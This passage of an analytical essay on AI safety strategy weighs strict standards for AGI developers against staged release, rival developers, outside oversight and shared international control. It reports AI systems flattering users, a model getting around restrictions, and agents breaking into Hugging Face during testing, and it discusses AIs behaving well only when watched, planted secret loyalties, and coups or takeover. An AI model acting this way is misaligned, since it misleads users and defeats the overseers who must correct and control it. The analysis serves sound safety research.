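Anyone who cites Christiano in favor of laxer standards has to address his largest concession. He thinks people can learn a great deal about alignment from experiments and failures. They already have toy models of alignment failures to study, and goals they cannot yet meet for understanding the inside of an AI system. He notes that people in other fields solve technical problems by trying something, watching it fail and fixing it, and that failure eventually settles even stubborn disputes about method. But companies will probably be able to build valuable AI products without solving alignment, so they will not be forced to solve it before it is too late, or have clear evidence of which small failures resemble the ones to come.

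Engineers have to change the design of a bridge that falls down, but a developer whose product pleases its customers is under no such pressure. It has to spend money on a problem that has not yet cost it anything. Christiano expects people to rely unusually heavily on careful reasoning for some of the most important questions. He concludes that the lack of pressure makes the institutional problem "vastly harder" but has a much smaller effect on the scientific one.

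He doesn't expect institutions to handle this well on their own either. In 2019 he thought the odds were even that humanity would respond well to a new problem with very high stakes, and COVID-19 lowered his confidence. He also thinks an agreement not to build powerful AI would need a kind of international coordination that has often failed when the stakes were clearer. Overall, he estimates roughly a 20 percent chance of losing control to misaligned AI, which is much less pessimistic than Yudkowsky's estimate but still an enormous risk to accept from a technology.

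The concession also changes who has to be careful. The 2017 plan requires only one project with an alignment mindset, because that project's pivotal act is supposed to protect the world from everyone else. Without the act, every developer whose system could cause a catastrophe needs enough of that mindset to look for problems its customers never see, or someone has to restrain the developers who lack it.

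### Which standards depend on the act

Of the strict standards, closure depends most heavily on the assumption of a pivotal act. A project that must stay ahead until it acts has to hide nearly everything that could help a rival. In a pivotal process, the same secrecy does harm, because developers need to share alignment results with one another and show regulators what their systems can do. They still have good reason to withhold the weights of a dangerous model, or a method that would bring a reckless developer up to the frontier, but that is a much narrower rule than secrecy by default.

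A long lead is also unnecessary, since no project needs a year or two alone with its AGI. Resources still matter, because a careful developer with weak systems can't use up the free energy or show anyone what the strongest AI can do. It has to keep roughly level with other developers while having enough slack to delay a release when its tests go badly, which competition might make difficult.

The case for strong protection against theft still holds, however, because nobody will know in advance how much damage a leak would do. In the earlier example, the theft in month 6 ruins the 2017 plan because the rival has the system running by month 9. In a pivotal process, the damage depends on whether everyone else has defenses ready by month 9. If Christiano is right that weaker systems can do much of the work, the defenses may be in place before month 0 and the leak does limited damage. If the defenders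 need an AI as strong as the stolen one, they may not begin until month 0 and could easily be too late.

| Standard | Without a pivotal act | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Closure | Mostly falls | Outsiders need evidence of danger and other developers need alignment results; only weights and the most dangerous methods call for secrecy |
| Multi-year lead | Falls | No project has to finish its safety work and act before anyone else arrives |
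| Other resources | Weaken | Careful developers have to keep up with the frontier, but none has to dominate it |
| Common good commitment | Weakens | No project gains power over humanity's future, though leaders still have to report dangers when it costs them |
| Trustworthy command | Weakens | Leaders no longer hold power over every state, but they still decide when to run or release a dangerous system |
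| Operational security | Stands | A thief gets the system without the safety work, and defenses may not be ready |
| Alignment mindset | Stands, for more organizations | Product success does not reveal the problem, and no careful project protects the world from careless ones |

Even the standards in the last two rows become somewhat less necessary. A single theft is no longer certain to defeat the plan, and if developers learn as much from experiments as Christiano expects, they have less need for one technical leader with almost unlimited authority.

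The table also covers only AI developers. Whoever controls Critch's pulse emitters could disable another country's computers, and whoever runs Kosoy's defense system may hold an aligned AI stronger than any on the market. Those operators would need trustworthy command and strong security at close to Yudkowsky's adequate level. Splitting control among several states would reduce the harm any one state could do but would also give a thief more places to break in.

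## The reply that deployment, rival developers and outside oversight can share the work

Christiano and Critch argue that no single project has to save the world, but their view still requires a lot of every developer whose system could cause a catastrophe. Other critics are less demanding and think a company with ordinary faults can be safe enough if other institutions catch what it misses. An AI company, a grant-maker and two computer scientists have each defended a version of this view. They disagree about how dangerous AI is, but none of them thinks everything depends on one nearly perfect organization.

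### Learning from the current system

OpenAI writes in *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025) that it used to picture AGI as a single moment when AI would go from solving toy problems to changing the world. A developer who expects such a jump can only practice for it, by treating weak systems with more caution than their abilities seem to call for. OpenAI did this with GPT-2, an early language model that it at first withheld for fear of malicious use. It now sees the first AGI as one point in a series of steadily more useful systems, and thinks the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one. On this view, each release shows the developer how people use and misuse the system, and gives society time to adapt. OpenAI concludes that deployment "aids rather than opposes safety".

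The company admits that this conclusion depends on whether progress is gradual or comes in a jump. It says people who expected a jump thought releasing ChatGPT was bad for safety, while people who expected gradual progress thought it was a chance to learn. It also cautions that lessons from earlier models are useful but not definitive for later ones. This is a large concession, since the argument relies on those lessons carrying over. The company does not promise to release everything, either. It might limit a risky model to trusted users, or release a technology that the AI developed but not the AI itself.

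OpenAI adds that no single organization can make AGI safe, and that industry, universities, governments and the public share the responsibility. OpenAI makes its money from releases, so it has an interest in believing that they help. That is a reason to check the argument carefully but not to dismiss it.

### Getting by with flawed organizations

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, does not assume such smooth progress. He argued in 2023 that humanity has a better than 10 percent chance of avoiding an AI takeover even in a future of "minimal dignity", in which the field that studies misaligned AI stops growing and discovers nothing surprising. He expects safety measures to be fallible, companies to game whatever standards they face, and even the best laboratories to employ some reckless people. But he thinks imperfect protections can still work, since most successful human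 ventures look messy up close.

In Karnofsky's account, developers first have to make roughly human-level AI systems safe, which he thinks could turn out to be trivial or extremely hard. Fairly simple measures might help, such as training some AIs to argue that other AIs are dangerous and having people check the arguments. If developers succeed, safe systems could soon far outnumber unsafe ones. Someone might still carelessly build a more dangerous system, but the safe AIs could do much to prevent that. They might find a cheap way to align stronger systems, help produce a demonstration of danger that persuades governments to act, or patch so many security holes that defenders gain the advantage over attackers. One such success could be enough, so Karnofsky does not think safety research has to keep up with AI progress for long.

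He takes three objections seriously. AI systems might quickly become much more powerful than their supervisors, even human-level systems might have dangerous goals, and a few misaligned AIs might do irreparable damage despite being outnumbered. He thinks each is less than 50 percent likely. If each were 50 percent likely and they were independent, the chance that all three were false would be 12.5 percent. His hope is therefore compatible with a very large risk, and he says he does not want his argument to make anyone relax.

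In 2023, Karnofsky found it reassuring that the leading models had learned mostly by predicting text, with very little reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a system for what it does. He worried about long tasks where people reward the outcome without supervising the steps, because an AI could then learn to deceive them. He guessed that developers would do more of this, and they did. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, writes that in mid-2023 the company got the first results that convinced it that it could scale up the training of reasoning models. These models work through a problem in steps before answering, and developers train them largely by rewarding correct results. Karnofsky's estimate of the chance that the early alignment problem turns out to be easy should therefore be somewhat lower.

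Karnofsky's position has different implications for the six standards than OpenAI's. Yudkowsky sorts projects into adequate and inadequate, whereas Karnofsky thinks every improvement in security, research or regulation slightly raises the odds of a good outcome. He could welcome a developer that met all six standards and still deny that humanity is lost without one.

### Defenses outside the model

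Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor put less weight on the developer than OpenAI or Karnofsky does. Their April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI with electricity and the internet, which changed the world but remained under human control. They accept that AI abilities will probably keep growing indefinitely. They want to stop those abilities from turning into power over the world, whereas Yudkowsky wants to ensure that a powerful AI has the right goals.

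Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is phishing, in which an attacker sends a deceptive email to steal someone's password. An AI that writes a persuasive message cannot tell whether it is for marketing or fraud, because the harm comes from how the attacker combines several harmless tasks. Training the AI to refuse would block honest users or fail to stop dishonest ones. Email filters, secure browsers and staff training work whether a person or an AI wrote the message. For bioweapons, they would similarly concentrate on screening purchases of dangerous materials. In *At a glance*, a list of their essays, they summarize one from 2024 by comparing a model that nobody can misuse to a computer that nobody can use for bad things.

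They apply the same reasoning to misaligned AI, arguing that an organization will not let a system make important decisions until it has done well on less important ones. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible stole them, its owners would shut it down and redesign it. They also expect adoption to be slow. Factories gained little productivity from electricity for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison's first central power station, because owners first had to redesign them around it. In a 2026 interview with Mounk, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan said he still expects AI's effects, good and bad, to take decades.

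Narayanan and Kapoor therefore oppose most attempts to limit who can obtain powerful AI, which they call nonproliferation. They argue that the necessary knowledge is already widespread and the cost keeps falling, so enforcement would have to become increasingly draconian. They also argue that restriction would create single points of failure. If most products depended on a few models, an attacker who found a flaw in one model could exploit it in every product that used it, much as computer worms spread through machines running Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. Restriction would also mean that fewer researchers could study the models closely.

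They prefer resilience, meaning the ability to limit harm and keep functioning when something goes wrong. Some of their proposals, such as early warning systems and whistleblower protections, would help whatever AI turns out to be, but others would help only if their view of AI is right. In the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they accept that promoting competition, releasing models openly and spreading authority among several regulators might make a superintelligent AI harder to control. They still cautiously recommend these measures and ask governments to be ready to change course. This is a serious weakness in the proposal, because governments cannot undo an open release.

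### What each substitute would replace

OpenAI, Karnofsky, Narayanan and Kapoor rely to different degrees on three substitutes for a developer that meets every standard itself: release in steps, competition among several developers, and outside oversight. With several developers competing, no single one controls the technology, and outsiders can compare their products and study the faults. Under outside oversight, regulators, independent testers or auditors examine a developer and, if they have the authority, can make it change its plans.

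| Substitute | Standards it is meant to replace | How it is supposed to work | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release in steps | Alignment mindset; the long lead | Real use reveals failures that nobody predicted, and safety work continues while the product is on sale | A failure that does its damage before release |
| Several developers | Trustworthy command; common good commitment; closure | No leader can impose a plan on everyone, and more researchers look for mistakes | A mistake that all the developers make |
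| Outside oversight | Trustworthy command; common good commitment; part of alignment mindset | People with no stake in the product can find faults and delay it | Whatever the developer does not show them |

None of these replaces operational security, and having several developers gives thieves more places to steal from. A regulator could require better security, but that would enforce the standard rather than make it unnecessary. Resilience comes closest to a substitute, because a stolen model does less harm if the people and systems the thief is likely to attack are well defended.

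Relying on deployment, rival developers or outside oversight also conflicts with closure, as a pivotal process does, because each can give information to a careless rival. Whether the help is worth that risk depends on how well users, rival researchers and inspectors catch mistakes.

### Three layers and a shared cause

OpenAI borrows the idea of layered defenses from fields such as aerospace and nuclear power. As a hypothetical example, suppose AI developers produce 1,000 dangerous faults, and staged release, rival developers and outside oversight each miss 10 percent of them. If the three layers fail independently, one fault gets past all of them (1,000 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1).

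Now suppose that for any given fault there is a 5 percent chance that a single cause defeats all three layers at once. In the other 95 percent of cases, they fail independently as before. The joint miss rate is then

0.05 + (0.95 × 0.001) = 0.05095,

or about 5.1 percent. About 51 faults get through instead of one, and the shared cause accounts for 50 of them.

| Layers | Each layer misses, apart from the shared cause | Chance of a shared cause | All layers miss |
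|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10% | none | 0.1% |
| 3 | 10% | 5% | 5.1% |
| 3 | 1% | 5% | 5.0% |
| 5 | 10% | 5% | 5.0% |
| 3 | 10% | 1% | 1.1% |
| 3 | 30% | none | 2.7% |

Making each layer ten times better, or adding two more, barely changes the result if the layers still share a cause of failure. The last row supports the critics of strict standards, because three poor layers that fail for different reasons let through about half as many faults as three good ones with a common weakness. Mediocre institutions could therefore be safer together than we would expect from the quality of each one, but only if their mistakes are unrelated.

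Testing each layer separately will not show whether the layers fail independently. Three layers that each miss 10 percent of faults would together miss 0.1 percent if their failures were independent, but 10 percent if they all missed the same faults. OpenAI says that it tests its safeguards both individually and together. That is the right approach, but a joint test can detect a shared cause of failure only if that cause is present during the test.

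Several shared causes of failure are plausible. An AI that behaved well whenever it detected that someone was watching could satisfy its developer, its first customers and an outside tester. Developers may also have the same blind spots because they use the same methods. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that AI researchers herd around popular ideas, and note that one design, the transformer, has dominated the field for most of a decade. Five companies that build transformers in similar ways might provide much less protection than five independent layers. Competition could also rush developers and regulators at the same time.

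Defenses outside the AI industry are more likely to be independent. An email filter can work even if the company that built the attacker's model made a mistake in training it, and a laboratory supplier can refuse a suspicious order without knowing anything about AI. This is the best argument for Narayanan and Kapoor's emphasis on such defenses. A sufficiently capable AI might still get around many of them at once, and its capability would then be the shared cause of their failure. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that defenders will have advanced AI too, and can look inside a suspect system in ways it cannot easily prevent.

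### Gradual progress, visible failures and time to react

People who defend the strict standards say that a sudden jump in AI ability would defeat all three substitutes at once. A developer learns about its next system from its current one only if the two are enough alike, and Yudkowsky argues that at the first critical try they will differ in the way that matters most. Scott Alexander, a writer and co-author of *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress, pressed Narayanan and Kapoor on AI systems that improve their own design. They replied in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, in September 2025 that many limits on an AI's power lie outside it, so it cannot overcome them by improving its own design. That is a good answer for an AI that needs people to buy it, connect it to their systems and trust it with decisions, but it is much less convincing for one that breaks into the computers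 it needs.

The substitutes also work only if people can see failures and trace them to their source. In the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor contrast transport with social media. When a vehicle causes harm, people can usually trace it to the product, and the company's reputation suffers immediately. Researchers still disagree about how much harm social media's recommendation algorithms have done, and regulators have been slow to act. They predict that some uses of AI will resemble transport and others social media. A system that deliberately hid its faults would be harder to judge than either, although its developer might still catch it by accident or by examining its inner workings.

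The reply also assumes there is enough time for someone to notice a failure, work out what caused it and change course before a stronger system makes the same mistake. Karnofsky allows that only months might separate human-level AI from something far more capable, though he thinks many AI workers could do a lot in those months. A legislature that needs two years to act would miss that period. Slow adoption by businesses would not help much either, because developers can start using a system internally without waiting for them.

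On this last point, both OpenAI and the two Princeton researchers have changed their positions. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*, OpenAI said in August 2026 that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable. Pachocki called for stronger safeguards and international coordination the next month. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, says that the company is pacing both development and release, and that a model must pass a safety review before each new stage. OpenAI trains its most advanced models without live internet access and relies mainly on isolation and monitoring during training, because it cannot yet be confident that the models are aligned. It still favors layered safeguards, but it now puts several of them in place before any customer uses the model.

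Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2025 that people could control AI without aligning it, using restrictions outside the model such as limited permissions and monitoring, and that this did not seem "particularly hard". In September 2026, after a series of incidents at AI companies, they wrote in their newsletter article *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* that control is not a solved problem. They said they had paid too little attention to risks during development and testing, and had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They also think that events support their belief in gradual change, because the misbehavior became public while it was still far from causing serious harm.

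Their remedy now includes standards for how AI companies govern themselves and legal liability for what a company's AI agents do. They don't ask for secrecy, a two-year lead or a technical leader with almost unlimited authority. But a developer that took their advice would have to limit what its AI can access, monitor it during testing, and reorganize so that its staff use the safety tools they have.

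## The reply that a single closed project concentrates power

Narayanan and Kapoor oppose restricting powerful AI partly because too many products would then depend on a few models. Researchers at Forethought worry more about the people who would control those models. A project that hides its AI from everyone else, stays years ahead of its rivals and can stop other countries from building AGI could dictate to governments, including its own. This objection doesn't assume that alignment will be easy. If anything, successful alignment increases the danger, because an AI that reliably does what its owners want is more useful to owners who want to rule.

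### One Western project or several

In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a rough research note from Forethought, Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson consider how merging the West's competing AGI developers into one project would affect racing, security and the distribution of power.

A merger would end the competition that tempts each Western company to neglect safety for speed. Hadshar and Davidson suspect that this benefit is smaller than it looks, because teams inside one project could still race each other and regulators could slow a race between separate companies. Competitors also have reasons to examine one another's systems and publish safety research, though it is unclear whether this outweighs the harm of racing.

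The effect on racing with China is harder to predict. Pooling computing power might give the West a longer lead, and so more time to pause when AI became dangerous. But China might merge its own projects in response, or try to delay the Western one, for example by blockading Taiwan. One big project might also be more bureaucratic and less inventive than several small ones. And a government that had justified the merger as the way to beat China would find it politically hard to pause, even with a comfortable lead.

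A single project would have fewer systems to defend and more money to spend on security. It would also be a more tempting target, and a very large project would have more staff and buildings to protect. Hadshar and Davidson think the project's model would be harder to steal but that thieves would try harder, and perhaps sooner. A government could instead provide strong security to several companies or require them to have it.

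They are more confident that a merger would concentrate power, and they describe three ways. The project would have more resources than any single company has now, and fewer outsiders would have the expertise and the motive to expose its misconduct. The rest of the world would get less access to advanced AI, because the project would have no competitor pushing it to sell its best systems widely and cheaply. The project would also become closely tied to the US government, since a president has limited time and would give one project more of it than each of several.

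A well-designed project could limit these effects by letting many companies adapt its models and sell access to them, and its charter could forbid political lobbying or investment in the media. Hadshar and Davidson reply that such limits would be matters of policy, whereas a company that faces competitors has to sell good products to survive. They have not seen a convincing explanation of what would stop the project from ignoring its checks and balances once it was powerful enough to do so.

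Their best guess is that centralization is probably net bad because it concentrates power, but they call the question very uncertain and warn against confidence in the opposite view. They also put the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10 percent, lower than many people do. An example with invented numbers shows how this estimate can change the conclusion. Suppose a merger cuts the risk of an AI takeover by a tenth of its present level but adds three percentage points to the risk of a permanent dictatorship. The merger removes 0.8 points of takeover risk for someone who puts that risk at 8 percent, and 8 points for someone who puts it at 80 percent. The two effects balance at a takeover risk of 30 percent, or at 15 percent for someone who thinks a dictatorship would be half as bad as an AI takeover.

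Yudkowsky's pessimism could therefore justify a merger that Forethought would reject. But Hadshar and Davidson also doubt that a merger would reduce the takeover risk much, since it might intensify the race with China. If it doesn't reduce the risk at all, pessimism about AI can't justify it.

### How a few people could use AI to take power

Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Hadshar describe the worst outcome in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Anyone who wants to seize a country, or hold on to one illegally, needs many other people to cooperate. Soldiers can refuse to fire, officials can resign and workers can strike. Advanced AI could do the work of all these people, and its owners would not need to persuade it.

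A leader could concentrate power openly by replacing soldiers and officials with AI systems built to be loyal to him personally. Each replacement might look like ordinary modernization. The public would discover the problem only when the leader gave an illegal order and nobody was left to refuse it.

A chief executive, or an engineer with enough access, could also train an AI to be secretly loyal to him while serving its customers well. If AI systems later did most of the work of building their successors, they could pass this loyalty on to later models, including ones that an army buys. This resembles Yudkowsky's worry about an AI that behaves well only to deceive its programmers, except that the hidden goal belongs to a person. Testers would have similar difficulty finding it.

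A small group could also gain power without an AI that was specially loyal to it, if it alone had the strongest AI. For a while, the group could be better than everyone else at hacking, planning and designing weapons, and it could act before others caught up.

Nobody has attempted such a coup, so the argument rests on reasoning about what AI could replace. But the 2017 plan would create several of the conditions for one. If a project limits information to those who need it, fewer people might notice a planted loyalty. A two-year lead may give a small group exclusive access for that long, and the group is supposed to use that access to carry out the pivotal act, overriding other governments.

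Yudkowsky's answer is trustworthy command, backed by a commitment to the common good. These standards are more useful for choosing good leaders than for restraining bad ones. A would-be dictator could understand the danger of misaligned AI well and still make a sincere-sounding promise to respect humanity's wishes.

Davidson and his colleagues would instead limit what anyone can do. They want developers to share powerful capabilities among several groups, let auditors look for secret loyalties, and train AI systems to refuse to help with coups. Sharing and outside audits conflict with strict closure, but operational security helps prevent secret loyalties, because a person who can secretly alter a model's weights can plant one.

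The two kinds of catastrophe also overlap. Someone who attempted an AI-enabled coup would have to trust the AI with weapons and remove the people who might have stopped it. If the AI were misaligned, it would be well placed to take power for itself.

### Deciding for people who never agreed

Even if nobody in the project abused its power, it would decide who may own large computers and how long the ban lasts, and billions of people would have no say in those decisions. Christiano objected that governments would see a pivotal act as a threat and resist it. The objection that the project lacks legitimacy would apply even if governments were too weak to resist.

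Mitchell Porter and Rob Bensinger argued about this in the comments under Yudkowsky's list. Porter said the plan was for whoever got AGI first to take over the world and install a benevolent interim regime. Bensinger answered that the phrase "taking over the world" suggests past conquests, which differed in important ways. Humanity survived without anyone conquering the world, but he thinks everyone will die if nobody stops the spread of AGI. He also argued that conquerors fought over scarce goods, whereas a superintelligence could produce more than enough for everyone, so it should matter little which group acts. The group could also commit to a process that gives its own values no extra weight in shaping the long-run future, he said.

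He conceded that the plan carried "serious risks and moral hazards" whether a company, a government or a group of governments ran the AGI. But he had not heard a plausible plan that left the spread of AGI unaddressed.

Porter doubted that the arrangement would last. He thought the people in charge would be strongly tempted to use their AGI for things other than stopping dangerous AI, and that controls on GPUs would eventually fail because people can compute in other ways. Anyone in that position, he wrote, even the UN Security Council, "becomes a kind of world government". Bensinger was also pessimistic about any group that might give in to such temptations, but suspected that their main disagreement was about how hard it would be to work out coherent extrapolated volition, humanity's considered wishes, before the first AGI. Porter hoped to work it out by then, which would make an interim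 regime unnecessary.

Bensinger's reply answers the charge of greed well, but the project would still lack consent. Firefighters may break down a door without asking because the law authorizes them in advance and a court can judge them afterward. Nobody would have authorized the project, and nobody could overrule it after a successful pivotal act. The project itself would also decide whether the emergency was real. Coherent extrapolated volition doesn't solve the problem of consent, since the operators would choose the method for working out what people would want on reflection, and that is different from what people have agreed to. Bensinger suggested that the operators could debate the question with the rest of the world before going further. That would help, but the operators would still decide when to end the debate.

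The legitimacy objection also applies to private developers. If AGI might kill everyone, each company that tries to build it imposes a risk on people who never accepted that risk. The objection therefore gives little reason to prefer several companies to one project, but it does support giving the public some authority over whoever builds AGI.

### Yudkowsky's doubts about a global project

Yudkowsky doesn't recommend a world monopoly either. He called a single global project "unrealistic" and advised readers against trying to create one, partly because of who would run it. His description has to assume that the project would somehow not answer to people like Donald Trump or Vladimir Putin, or to the UN Security Council, which he plainly doesn't expect of a real one. He preferred a smaller project with the right people in charge.

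Yudkowsky mostly fears leaders who do not understand alignment and will run the AGI too early, while Hadshar and Davidson of Forethought fear leaders who understand what an aligned AGI would let them do. A real government project could have leaders with both faults.

Critics who raise the power objection against defenders of the standards should therefore say which proposal they mean. The objection is strongest against the pivotal act. It also counts against a national project that politicians control, but Yudkowsky opposed that too. It is weakest against MIRI's more recent call for an international halt, though governments would need considerable power to enforce one.

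### Designs that share control

Some researchers have tried to keep the benefits of a central project while limiting what its leaders can do. The most detailed plan is in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (January 2026). The plan follows the model of Intelsat, the international organization that set up the first global network of communications satellites.

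The founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The last four are essential to the supply of advanced chips. China could join later, and Taiwan would not be a founder, which the plan's author hopes would make Chinese membership more likely. Members would fund the project and do no large training runs outside it without its approval. Non-members that also refrained from such runs would get a share of the profits, cheap access to some models and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty.

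Shares in the project would determine votes. The United States would have 52 percent, the other founders 15 percent between them, and countries in good standing 10 percent. Other members, including companies, could buy the remaining 23 percent, but company shares would carry no votes. Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, such as what goals to give the AI or whether to release its weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders.

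The main check on American power is the requirement that the founders agree. If companies bought all 23 percent, only 77 percent of the shares would carry votes. The American 52 percent would be about 68 percent of those, enough for a two-thirds majority without any allies. The United States would still need five of the eight other founders to agree. But the draft treaty attached to the plan includes only the two-thirds vote and omits the founders' agreement, so governments that signed it as written could lose that check.

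The project would also have physical and technical safeguards. Half the data centers would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to switches that shut the data centers down. The project would encrypt the model's weights and divide them among the founders, if this is technically possible, and two-thirds of the founders would have to agree to decrypt them. These measures make it harder for one country to seize the project, but they are weaker once the founders have unlocked a model for daily use, because half the machines that run it would be in the United States.

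The January plan involves a different comparison from Hadshar and Davidson's verdict on centralization, though the two seem to conflict. Its main alternatives are a US-only government project, private development under regulation, and a project under the United Nations. It would constrain any one country more than the US-only project would. Its author admits that the founding group would be unjust to most of the world's population and that a UN project would have more legitimacy, but he considers a UN project less feasible. He also has doubts about whether the plan is better than well-regulated private development. The plan has a safety drawback too, because it would fund training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen, bringing AGI sooner in exchange for more control over it.

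Forethought accepts something close to Porter's point about government. In *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), it says the first project to build AGI could become a de facto world government if AI progress accelerates enough. Forethought therefore wants a coalition of democracies to run the project under explicitly temporary rules. The draft treaty would require permanent rules within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first. Forethought doesn't currently plan to develop most of this work further.

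Another design limits the central project to pre-training models and testing them for dangerous abilities. Several private companies would then adapt the models, turn them into products and compete to sell them. Only the project could train a larger model, so Western companies would have no reason to race to train one. The project could not sell anything, lobby politicians or charge monopoly prices.

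This would reduce the project's commercial and political power, but the project would still have the strongest models before anyone else. To test them properly, it would have to at least partly develop them into working research agents. If someone planted a secret loyalty during pre-training and it survived the later stages, it would spread to every company's products. Hadshar and Davidson present the idea as a possibility to explore, and nobody has shown that the proposed limits would hold against a determined leader.

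### The case against a national crash program

A single closed project could also provoke rival countries. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (a former chief executive of Google) and Alexandr Wang (then head of the data company Scale AI) argued against a "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence. They said the plan assumes that rivals will let it succeed, but a rival that expects to end up at America's mercy has a strong reason to stop it. They expect rivals to sabotage any state's bid for sole control of advanced AI, with cyberattacks or even strikes on data centers, a situation they call mutual assured AI malfunction.

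Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman reach a similar conclusion from the premises of those who want to race. In *The Manhattan Trap* (2024), they grant that superintelligence could give its owner a decisive military advantage. A rival then has reason to attack before the other side finishes. The winner has to control a system it built in a hurry, and whoever commands that system gains power that threatens liberal democracy in the winning country. Katzke and Futerman argue that both sides would do better by holding back, provided each can trust the other to do the same.

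Secrecy makes this problem worse, because a rival that can't see what a project is doing has to guess and may assume the worst. A project might reassure its rivals by showing them how it limits its own use of AGI, but it would have to reveal more than Yudkowsky's plan allows.

In 2026 the US government became more involved with the AI companies but did not merge them. Futurism's *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry* reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said early in the year that it "might be better" if building AGI were a government project, but that this did not seem very likely on the current path. In June, Trump asked developers to let the government examine their strongest new models up to a month before launch. Buntz (2026), in *Trump’s AI push turns government into reviewer, warfighter supplier and possible shareholder*, reported that submission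 was voluntary and that Trump had dropped an earlier version with a 90-day review after Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and the investor David Sacks objected.

Proposals for public ownership of AI developers went further than before. OpenAI reportedly discussed giving the government a 5 percent stake, and Trump told *TIME* "I might" when asked about investing in OpenAI and Anthropic, according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*. The model would be the government's purchase of 9.9 percent of the chipmaker Intel, which came with no board seat. Adam Thierer opposed all such plans in R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), arguing that every major technological revolution eventually brings calls for central control in the name of safety or shared wealth.

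The Trump administration has announced two AI task forces, neither of which has the job of building AI. In October, Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force" that will consult AI companies, public interest groups and others, Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reported. (Trump had ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".) On November 5, the Justice Department announced its own task force, which coordinates law enforcement and advises on legislation, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*.

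Whether this counts as centralization depends on the definition. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, argues that nationalization usually begins with equity stakes, dependence on government contracts and national-security vetoes, and that by this measure it is already under way. Hadshar and Davidson also expect heavy government involvement, but point out that defense contracts and partnerships can provide it without a single project.

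Their analysis suggests a worry about the American path, because ties to the government are one of the three ways a merger would concentrate power, and several companies can develop such ties without merging. If they all depended on the same White House, a president might gain influence over every leading AI system while the companies kept racing each other. That would bring some of the harm of centralization without its main benefit. There is little evidence of this so far, since the review is voluntary and the stakes have only been discussed.

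### What several developers could be asked to meet

The power objection is mainly about how many organizations hold AGI and who can check them, whereas most of the six standards concern how each organization behaves. A regulator could require several developers to meet the same security standard, and Hadshar and Davidson say better security helps whether there is one project or many. Each developer could also have a technical leader who expects alignment to be hard. If that leader had almost unlimited authority, as Yudkowsky asks, power would be concentrated inside each company instead. A leader who could stop a project but not direct it alone would provide most of the safety benefit with much less risk.

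The objection changes what trustworthy command requires more than it weakens the standard. Leaders who could misuse AGI need more supervision than Yudkowsky's scheme provides, with auditors who can look for secret loyalties and outsiders who can remove the people in charge. A commitment to the common good is still welcome but can't replace that supervision. Closure also has to be narrower, much as it would in a pivotal process, because inspectors need to see whom a developer's systems obey as well as what they can do.

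The long lead is the hardest standard to meet with several developers. Two competitors can't both be two years ahead of each other. They could both be two years ahead of less careful developers, which is the lead Yudkowsky has in mind, but then each must be careful and believe that the other is too. If either doubts this, they will race and lose the time for safety work. For several developers to meet all six standards, they therefore need a way to verify one another's conduct, or a government that can hold all of them back.

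## Whether failures appear while they can still be corrected

Staged release has a longer record than the other substitutes for strict standards. OpenAI has relied on it for years and has published detailed accounts of its own failures, so its history helps show how well staged release works.

OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reviews the company's first two years of selling access to GPT-3, an early language model. Staff had prepared mainly for political disinformation, but they stopped hundreds of users who misused the model for a much wider range of purposes, such as advertising dubious medical products and acting out racist fantasies. They had also capped the length of the text customers could generate, because earlier propaganda campaigns had relied on long articles, but a pilot study showed that such limits had little effect on rule-breaking. Releasing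 the model showed the company where its forecasts were wrong, and these mistakes did little damage because a spammer with a language model can do only limited harm.

### Five conditions

For release in steps to replace foresight when more is at stake, five things have to be true of each serious failure:

1. It first appears when the stakes are low, for instance in a weak system or a small trial.
2. Someone sees it, recognizes what it is and tells a person who can act.
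3. The developer can undo it.
4. The lesson carries over to the next system.
5. The fix is ready before that system arrives.

All five conditions have to hold, whereas with layers of defense any one layer can stop a fault. If each condition held independently for 90 percent of failures, all five would hold for only about 59 percent.

Four cases from OpenAI's recent history test these conditions. In the last three, the AI was working as an agent, carrying out long tasks on a computer by itself.

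| Case | What happened | Who noticed | How long it took | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | ChatGPT began flattering users and endorsing their doubts, anger and impulses | Users, after some of OpenAI's testers had sensed a problem before release | Three days from the start of the rollout to recognition, about five to full withdrawal | Tests for flattery; bad behavior can now block a launch |
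| Long-running model, reported July 20, 2026 | The model got around restrictions during limited internal use | OpenAI, which was monitoring the trial | OpenAI gave no date for the discovery, but had restored access several weeks before its report | New tests based on the failures; a monitor that judges whole sessions |
| Hugging Face intrusion, July 2026 | Agents under test broke into a company that hosts AI models and data | Hugging Face, which disclosed it on July 16 | OpenAI traced it to its own agents on July 20, nine days after the break-in began | Training pauses; wider monitoring; rules for stopping a run |
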